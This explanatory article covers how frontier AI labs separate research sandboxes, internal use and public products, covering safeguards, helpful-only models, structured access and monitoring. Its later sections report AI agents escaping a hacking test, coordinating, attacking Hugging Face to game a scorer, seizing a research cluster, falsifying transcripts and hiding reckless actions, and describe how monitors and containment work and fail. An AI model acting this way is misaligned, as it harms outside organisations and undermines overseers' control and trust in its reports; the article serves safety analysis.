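# Sandbox versus production models in the release practice of frontier AI labs

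## From training run to public product

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They rarely sell a new model as soon as it exists. Researchers study it first, and employees may then use it in their own work. Customers get it last, often in a version that will do less than the one employees used. Some models never reach customers. In terms borrowed from software engineering, a model meant only for research is "in the sandbox", and a model that serves customers is "in production". Whether the two can be clearly separated depends on what a model is, how developers make it, and where they add the limits on its behaviour.

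### What training produces

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. To set them during training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. The software that runs a finished model is fairly standard, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on how developers release AI, describes weights as both information, in a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does practical work on the right computer.

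Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection. For example, the training data listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's testing and risks.) A pretrained model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with more questions, because the web is full of quizzes. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer they want. They also train it to refuse some requests.

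Developers save snapshots during a training run, and each snapshot is a complete set of weights that someone can run, test or train in a new direction. The run therefore produces a family of related models, one of which is the product.

### Where the limits go in

"Safeguards" is the usual word for measures that limit what a model will do for a user. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it for measures that prevent misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the research institute GovAI, lists five current practices. Two work on the model itself (post-training and filtering the pretraining data), and two work at deployment (monitoring and access control). The fifth is evaluation before release, which informs the decision to release and the design of the other four.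 The most important distinction for telling versions of a model apart is whether a safeguard is inside the weights or outside them.

Refusal training and data filtering shape a model's weights, so a person who copies the weights also copies the effects of both, including the refusals. That person can then try to train the refusals away.

A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests to a model or the model's answers, and can block or redirect them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, the company released that model in June with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (training another model on its outputs), and work that would speed up frontier AI development. When the cybersecurity classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus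 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, although the underlying model can do much more. Developers can also change such safeguards quickly. Within two days of publishing the card, Anthropic changed how the AI development safeguard behaved.

The last kind of safeguard is a set of rules about who may have an account, what they may use it for, and what happens if they break the terms. Rules alone are weak against people who intend to break them. Anthropic already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and said one reason it added a classifier was that the developers most willing to violate the terms were the ones it least wanted to help.

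### One model in several versions

A developer can make two versions of a model by keeping the same weights and changing what surrounds them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current example, in which one underlying model has a version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the general public and a more permissive version for organisations that apply. The other method is to train a snapshot of the model for a different purpose, which produces a sibling with its own weights.

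The most important variant for testing is the "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions and does not refuse. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) defines such models as those trained without safety constraints, and reports that leading AI companies widely use them internally for red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and for checking alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend).

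Labs keep a helpful-only version of a model because refusals hide ability. If a model declines to plan a crime, the tester learns nothing about how good the plan would have been. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so Anthropic learned more from the helpful-only version, which fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need. Two months later the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called that result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy to separate strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Still, Anthropic could have missed the change between the two models if it had tested only the finished products.

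Zhao and Dong describe another use for helpful-only models, which is detecting failures in safety training. If a safety-trained model produces harmful answers that resemble those of its unrestricted counterpart, the safety training has probably failed somewhere. Zhao and Dong argued that outside researchers had no such counterpart, so they made Jinx, a helpful-only variant of popular open-weight models. Helpful-only models are imperfect tools, because training a model not to refuse can change other behavior, such as how readily it agrees with a user's delusions, and some of these models still occasionally refuse.

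Developers describe their models' safeguards loosely. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, yet the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. "Without safeguards" often means without the added classifiers. A helpful-only model also lacks the trained refusals, which is a much bigger difference.

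### Three places, and what "sandbox" means

Models differ in where they run as well as in their version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's precautions by three such locations: sandboxed research environments, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model on computers that are supposed to be cut off from everything else. In internal deployment, only the company that developed the model can use it, for instance to write code or run experiments. In external deployment, which software engineers call production, the model serves customers or the public.

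In computer security, a sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. By extension, people call a model a sandbox model when its developer has reserved it for research. Such a model need not be isolated, and may run on ordinary company machines connected to the internet. Conversely, a coding assistant on public sale may run every program it writes in an isolated environment. Isolation is a property of computers and networks that an engineer can test, whereas research-only status is a decision about who may use the model, which a manager can quickly reverse.

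Regulatory sandboxes, which the EU's AI Act provides for, are programmes in which an authority lets companies try out a product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. They concern legal permission, not whether a model is isolated or who inside a company may use it.

### The simple distinction and what it assumes

Put simply, labs keep permissive and untested models in the sandbox and move restricted and tested ones to production. This separation is appealing because researchers need to see what a model can do at its worst, customers mostly do not, and a mistake made in isolation should hurt nobody outside.

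Company policies partly follow this pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve include safeguards at deployment, and eleven include measures to keep the weights from being stolen, which roughly matches the simple distinction between guarding the file inside the company and restricting the service outside it. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment. But eight also set conditions for halting development, so most of these companies accept that a model could be too dangerous to keep building even if nobody outside used it.

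OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards for some models even if they are never released. For a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the level OpenAI calls "High", the company commits to security controls during development and robust safeguards before deployment. For a model at the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without a human directing each step.

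The simple distinction makes three assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

- The places are separate. A model under study cannot reach the outside world, and employees who use a model at work are not already exposing other people to its mistakes.
- The versions are separate. The public gets something different in kind from what the laboratory keeps. This is easier to believe of a helpful-only sibling with its own weights than of two products that share identical weights and differ by a classifier and a list of approved accounts.
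- What is inside stays inside. Nobody steals the weights, the model does not get out of its test environment, and outsiders cannot rebuild its abilities from its answers.

Anthropic engages external evaluators to test its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, so people outside the company may use a permissive version well before launch. This makes for better testing, but it also means that safety depends on who has access.

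### Ways of giving access

A developer can keep a model for internal use only, host it, or publish its weights. Hosting means running the model on servers that the developer or its partners control and letting users send requests over the internet. Publishing the weights lets anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight. Developers keep more control after release when they host a model than when they publish its weights, and OpenAI's early language models show how the industry came to see this.

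In 2019 OpenAI at first published only the smaller versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it believed they would write less convincing fake news. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure and considers it a blunt method. A smaller model is worse at nearly everything, so harmless uses are limited along with harmful ones, and anyone who has downloaded it can modify it at will. Microsoft researchers ran into a similar problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate replies or found substitute code online and gained full use of the model.

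Shevlane argues that a model is "how to" information, and that a developer cannot share just enough of such information to allow only good uses, because users either know too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. The developer also cannot take the information back if it proves harmful, and recipients can pass it on.

Shevlane calls the alternative structured access, which lets people use a tool without giving them the information they would need to recreate it. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and a developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer could stop people using a model for medical diagnosis by removing medical text from the training data or by turning away customers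 who want it for that purpose. These controls are worth little without controls on modification and reproduction, which prevent users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the use controls.

GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020, was an early example of a developer providing access to a model while keeping its weights. Approved users reached it through a web page or a programming interface. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could monitor how people used the model, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that an open release would help people mass-produce disinformation. The arrangement also allows a developer to offer customers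 different tiers of access to one model, and the permissive versions of 2026 build on that idea.

Users of a hosted model can train a new model on its answers, and the query limits that Shevlane suggests can only slow them down. Hosting also costs money that a university laboratory may not have. Shevlane considered protections for downloadable models as well, including weights that work only with a secret key, but judged that controlling software on someone else's computer is "an uphill struggle".

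The more political objection is that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which have services to sell and are accountable to few people for their decisions about who gets access. Shevlane replies that open release distributes less power than it seems to. People who download a model can use it as they like but gain no say in how others use it, and those who already have money, data or legal authority may benefit most. This is a fair answer to the claim that publishing weights makes society more equal, but it does not show that companies will make good decisions about access. Shevlane looks to governments or independent bodies to set the standards for those decisions.

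All of these controls assume that the user is outside the developer. Shevlane describes two broad options for deployment, in which users either run a copy on their own hardware or connect to the developer's, and both make this assumption. It does not hold for an employee who can open the weights file or who works all day with an unreleased version.

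## Models used only inside the company

Employees of AI companies work every day with models that nobody outside the company can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization".

The definition covers systems, meaning weights together with what surrounds them, such as prompts and databases. A model can therefore remain internally deployed after its public launch if staff use their own version of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes in internal use both unreleased models and released models that staff run with added capabilities, wider access or fewer filters.

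A closed preview for selected customers is external deployment. Stix and colleagues draw on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that counts release to private customers as external. Claude Mythos Preview met this definition on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that a few partners would get it for defensive cybersecurity but did not put it on general sale. Access for outside evaluators is harder to classify, since they are neither part of the company nor its customers. Developers usually describe this access as testing.

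Testing by the company's own staff also differs from internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, separate the two by whether the system is operational: during development people are still building the tool, while in internal deployment it performs tasks and produces value for the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, separates them by how many people have the model. It uses "development access" when specific teams are testing or improving a model, and "broad deployment" when many teams have it for normal use. Both distinctions depend on whether people are studying the model or relying on it, and a company can do both at once.

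### How internal use differs from public use

Kwon and Casper list several differences, including configuration. Employees may get a helpful-only version, and the company may let an internal system do things that customers' systems cannot, such as read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Companies accept weaker safeguards because they control the environment and know who the users are.

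That is a reasonable answer to the risk of misuse by strangers, but it does little about the model's own mistakes, which extra permissions make more serious. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's staff found the model unusually reliable and came to use it widely, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models. In its rare failures, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions occasionally seemed to hide that they had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. The model that Anthropic's partners later received was better behaved than the versions its employees had given more freedom.

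Employees also have deeper access than customers, whose requests go through an interface that limits and logs them. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, change its behavioural guidelines or connect it to new tools, and could cause harm with it deliberately or through carelessness. Delaney and colleagues treat such insiders as one of two main sources of danger from internal models, the other being a model that misbehaves without being instructed to.

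Companies also use internal models differently from public ones. Kwon and Casper's examples are analysing detailed data on users' behaviour, planning strategy from confidential information, and automating AI research. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

Finally, outsiders are unlikely to notice when an internal system misbehaves. There are no public users to complain, or to prompt investigations by researchers and journalists, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them or the law makes it report. Even a frank company may be unable to publish its evidence. Anthropic concluded that human research, not help from AI, explained the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, and it interviewed the people involved to confirm this. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* quotes the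 company describing those interviews as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.

Internal systems also change more continuously. Customers want stable versions, so public models tend to change at identifiable releases. A company can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems without such releases, so a safety assessment of it can quickly go out of date.

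### How far ahead internal models are

The simplest measure is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its release. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, exactly six weeks before it announced the model in April and released it to selected partners. The general public waited until June for a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5.

Delaney and colleagues give a gap of about six months before release for GPT-4. They suggest that the gap has since shortened, citing three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5, but that is how long an outside evaluator had access. OpenAI may have had the model for much longer. The more recent Astra case gives little sign of shortening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company was running training experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates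 the public release to early September. Astra therefore existed inside OpenAI for at least six weeks before release, although staff can't necessarily use a model for their work while it is in training.

Six weeks matter more when models improve quickly, so the internal models' capabilities are also relevant. Mathematics provides some unusually clear evidence of these capabilities because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Under the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, certain zeros of a particular function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

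In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its mathematical library have verified the result. *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge used "the firm's Claude chatbot", which could mean a public version or an internal one, so the August result is better evidence about unreleased models.

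OpenAI's case shows that a release does not necessarily close the gap between a company's internal and public models. On 8 September, within days of releasing Astra, its best public model, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the model responsible as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The model worked as a group of around 10,000 agents, copies that each carry out tasks with little supervision.

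A dispute over credit followed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about his and Alpöge's progress on the problem and adopting their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said the company's internal model had solved a related problem using an entirely different method. If the model had been public, other mathematicians could at least have tried to see how it approached the problem without hints.

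However, internal models are not always far ahead of a company's products. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of agents took a little under two weeks to turn the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check. The agents ran on an internal research model that Anthropic calls "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", one of its products. Companies keep models internal for many reasons besides greater ability.

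### How much work they do

A company can also get ahead by using AI more heavily than its customers do. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent running time for each day a person worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

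These numbers do not mean that research at OpenAI had become three times faster. An agent can spend hours on something useless, and other parts of the work, such as the supply of computing power, can hold up progress. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The count covers coding agents in general, so it measures how much OpenAI uses AI, not how good its unreleased models are.

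Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a post reproduced by Liberty that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". According to the post, productivity had risen so much that the team moved some of its plans forward by six months. These claims deserve some caution because Sottiaux was promoting a new product.

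In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use at Anthropic, employees made several claims that the model had independently delivered major research contributions. The claims did not hold up when the company investigated them. People who have just received an impressive model are not very reliable judges of how much it has helped them. The episode doesn't show that Sottiaux is wrong, since shipping software sooner is different from making a research discovery, and probably easier.

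### A model that builds the product

It is unclear whether a model is in the sandbox or in production if no customer can reach it but it writes the code behind the company's products and helps to train its successor. Something close to this already happens. Sottiaux's team moved forward plans for products that customers would use, with Astra's help.

A model used only inside the company is internally deployed by the definitions above. The company relies on it, so it is no longer merely in development, but it is not in production in the usual sense because it does not serve customers. This label does not settle how careful the company should be with the model.

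If researchers keep a model in an isolated environment, give it programming problems, score its answers and delete them, the model is in a sandbox in every sense. If the company instead gives all its engineers access, but only to ask questions, the model is internally deployed, yet its answers have no effect until a person reads them and acts on them.

The important change comes when the model can edit code that other people run, because a mistake can then affect a customer who has never used the model. The same employees have access as before and customers still have none, but the model's output now goes somewhere different, and the amount of it that a person checks on the way has changed.

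Even if a model used inside the company writes production code, there is a good objection to calling it a product. Human programmers write production code too, and nobody would say that a company had released them to the public. The model's code goes through review and automated tests, and the company decides what to ship. But this doesn't justify treating the model as a research toy. A sensible company limits what a new programmer can change, reviews the changes and keeps a record of them, and the model needs the same treatment for the same reasons.

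Review also has to keep up with the amount of work. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. OpenAI's researchers still step in often, which is inconvenient but gives them a chance to notice problems. As agents become able to work longer without help, that check will weaken unless companies replace it.

The effects of a model's work are harder to contain when it helps train a successor than when it writes code. A model can affect its successor by writing training data, building its practice tasks, or grading its answers. Delaney and colleagues are mainly worried about deliberate sabotage of this work, by a model or an employee, but an honest mistake could spread in the same way. Engineers who find a faulty line of code can usually undo the change. A flaw in training data may spread across the successor's weights, where nobody can locate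 it, and remain there after the company has retired the older model. If the successor goes on sale, customers get the flaw too. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because internal decisions shape later public systems.

The current strength of this influence is uncertain. Anthropic did not think that AI assistance explained Mythos Preview's gains, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. But a model could introduce a flaw without directing the research if it does enough of the routine work that people stop checking it.

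Who has access to a model mainly determines who can misuse it. How much harm its mistakes can do depends on what it can change without anyone checking and whether the company could undo those changes. By that standard, the model in this example belongs with production systems, even though a company could reasonably use fewer refusals and filters for its own staff than for the public.

The standard can be difficult to apply. Kwon and Casper point out that when a system can call other AI systems, alter the code they depend on and launch training runs, it is hard to say where the system ends. Checking its inputs, reviewing its outputs or auditing it once a year would each miss part of the risk.

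### How companies say they manage internal use

If internal models can do this much, companies should test them before employees start to rely on them. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about this in surveys in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI said both times that outside evaluators had completed their safety tests after broad internal deployment. In 2025, one other company said it had completed external tests before such deployment, and another said it had done so only for hacking ability, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested).

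The companies also disagreed about how much risk management internal use needs. In 2025 one had no formal requirements, while another required the same effort as for external release. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework and said that it had no model at the Critical level. In 2026 it wrote that a model with High cybersecurity capability, a lower level, could plausibly succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research if the model were also inclined to try and able to work independently for long periods.

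In its 2026 answer, OpenAI also described a new safeguard for its standard internal coding agents. A second AI system reads their conversations, reasoning and actions, and raises an alert when an agent seems to be acting against its user's intent or breaking internal rules. Unlike ordinary misuse filters, this addresses the model's own behaviour. But monitoring catches problems after staff have started using a model, and the *AI Safety Index* recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

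Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before giving an early version to staff widely. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company wanted assurance that it would not damage internal infrastructure. Anthropic thus treated giving the model to employees as a decision that needed its own evidence. It had never held such a review before, which suggests that staff had begun using earlier models without a comparable pause. However, a day is short for finding rare failures, and some of the severe incidents came to light only in testing and internal use.

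Other companies' practices are harder to compare. Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its safety framework, according to the *AI Safety Index*. One company said in 2026 that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses every interaction for abnormal activity, and applies misuse filters to its own staff. So not every company gives its employees a less restricted model, though this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Each question on internal deployment in the 2026 survey was answered by only two of the five companies that returned it.

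After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI restricted its training environment and extended its monitoring. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 7 August, with preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI allowed staff to run the model only in research environments with higher security.

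Over the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to the Astra-class training it analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers seem to have moved much of their work to models without the new restrictions. A rule for one internal model can make that model safer to use, but it may not slow the company down very much.

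## Isolated test environments and their limits

In August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments, relying on them to contain the model. These environments are sandboxes in the strict sense. Agents need sandboxes because they take actions as well as write text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that virtual computers in the cloud carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation.

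A sandbox should keep a model away from everything outside the test, including the company's other systems and the internet. In most tests it should also keep agents apart from one another, so that each agent's score reflects its own ability.

### Degrees of isolation

The strictest sandbox has no network access, so the model can use only the files and programs that the tester put on the machine. A filtered network lets the model reach a few approved services or websites. With live internet access, the model can reach any site that a person with a browser could, so safety depends on the model avoiding harmful actions and on whoever is monitoring it.

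According to OpenAI, its test environments varied by task. Some had no internet access or tools, while others let agents install software from an internal service or read web pages through a store governed by central rules. An agent without internet access may therefore still have a network connection, and its isolation depends on how secure the services on that network are.

Sealing every test would be safer for outsiders, but it would make some tests less informative. For example, a test of an agent that customers will use for online research has to give it something to search. A model may also behave differently if it detects that the test environment is artificial, so a sealed test can miss behaviour that appears only with real systems and people.

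Sealing off a test environment can also make a task impossible, which can give an agent a reason to try to escape. On 8 May 2026, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and, in one attempt, tried and failed to break through to the internet.

One compromise is to build a closed copy of the outside world. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes offline environments for training and testing. Such a copy contains only what its builders thought to include, and testers can't use it to see how a model would treat a stranger who replies.

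### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Each task asks an agent to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a short piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and had assigned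 work to one another.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Over the following days they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI started the investigation that traced the breach to the company's own agents.

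The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer instead. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, although some refused. The attack gained them nothing, because they already had a way to fake the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

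The incident is strong evidence against the assumption that a sandbox is separate from the outside world. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, though it had switched off Sol's cybersecurity classifiers for the test. A model's status as a research model or a product therefore did not determine whether it took part.

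The isolation also failed because people did not act on what they saw. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed testing within days.

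The incident is much weaker evidence of how models behave for customers. The agents lacked the standing instructions, classifiers and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in production. The company later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure on the same test and found that the production ChatGPT setup could reduce this more than a hundredfold. That result comes from the company's own test of one kind of task. If an unprotected agent attacked infrastructure in one run out of ten, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one run in a thousand, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test.

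METR's account has limits. It did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigators could not run the main research model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that these agents misled them. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI and Hugging Face also reported the breach, so the broad facts do not depend on this analysis alone, but the investigators' explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

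### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in the same month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Internet access was on and cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the model did not have to escape from anything. The institute published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cybersecurity testing. METR cites that report in noting that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

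A model may misbehave in an open test because it thinks everything around it is part of the exercise. A tester could check this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target is real and unconnected to the test. If the model behaved just as badly, confusion about what was real could not be the whole explanation.

Better behaviour in a replay would be harder to interpret, because the model might treat real targets more carefully than pretend ones, or it might have recognised the replay as another test. The more easily a model can identify a closed, artificial test, the less a tester can learn from its good behaviour there.

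Both incidents undermine the idea of a separate sandbox. OpenAI tried to contain its agents and failed, while the institute chose an open environment, so its test was never isolated. But neither incident shows how often the same models would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the testers had removed protections that customers' versions normally have.

In addition to the incidents at OpenAI and the institute, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed evaluations in which models gained access to real organisations.

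### The August pause and the cost of monitoring

OpenAI first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a longer pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The pause did not cover all training. OpenAI said it paused because of the July incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

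OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, its automated monitors covered most internal coding agents and many training runs, but not the ExploitGym tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, monitoring covers all tool use.

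In the new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

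OpenAI says monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the "inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is too broad, and eWeek makes a similar mistake. If half of a project's compute went on monitored inference, monitoring would add about a tenth to the project's total. That is still a lot of compute, and OpenAI says the overhead varies greatly between tasks.

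### Disclosing incidents

OpenAI now keeps a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, of incidents in which its models affected outsiders. The company calls the July attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes OpenAI's disclosure policy. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal Safety Advisory Group resolves any disagreements. The company says it also looks for incidents itself. In one case it published, a model in training took data from a government statistics website without authorisation.

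This gives outsiders more information, but the company still decides what to publish. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The state wants a court to order the company to adopt safeguards.

### Different safeguards for each stage

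The scheme that OpenAI published on 18 November covers models from research through internal deployment to external deployment. At every stage, the company combines training the model to behave well, limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The balance between these measures changes from stage to stage. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

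During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Its most advanced models train without live internet access. A sandbox restricts what a model may do, a virtual machine separates the work from the host computer, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Monitors cover everything these models do. If one of them gets online, security staff receive an alert and its work stops automatically.

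OpenAI is stricter here than with finished products because the models may not have completed their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers do, and training involves vast numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice a problem or decide what to do about it, which can be much longer. On 20 September an agent in training got limited internet access through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours, as 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then suspended training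 and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

In internal deployment, OpenAI employees use the model outside the sandbox. The model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI acknowledges greatly changes the risk. Before this step, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can detect bad behaviour. Some tests replay employees' past coding sessions to see what the new model would do. From this stage on, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring.

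Employees are subject to the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public, which is stricter than usual for internal models. By default, staff who use OpenAI's coding agent must also have a second system review risky actions. Monitoring still covers all use of the most advanced models and focuses particularly on attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

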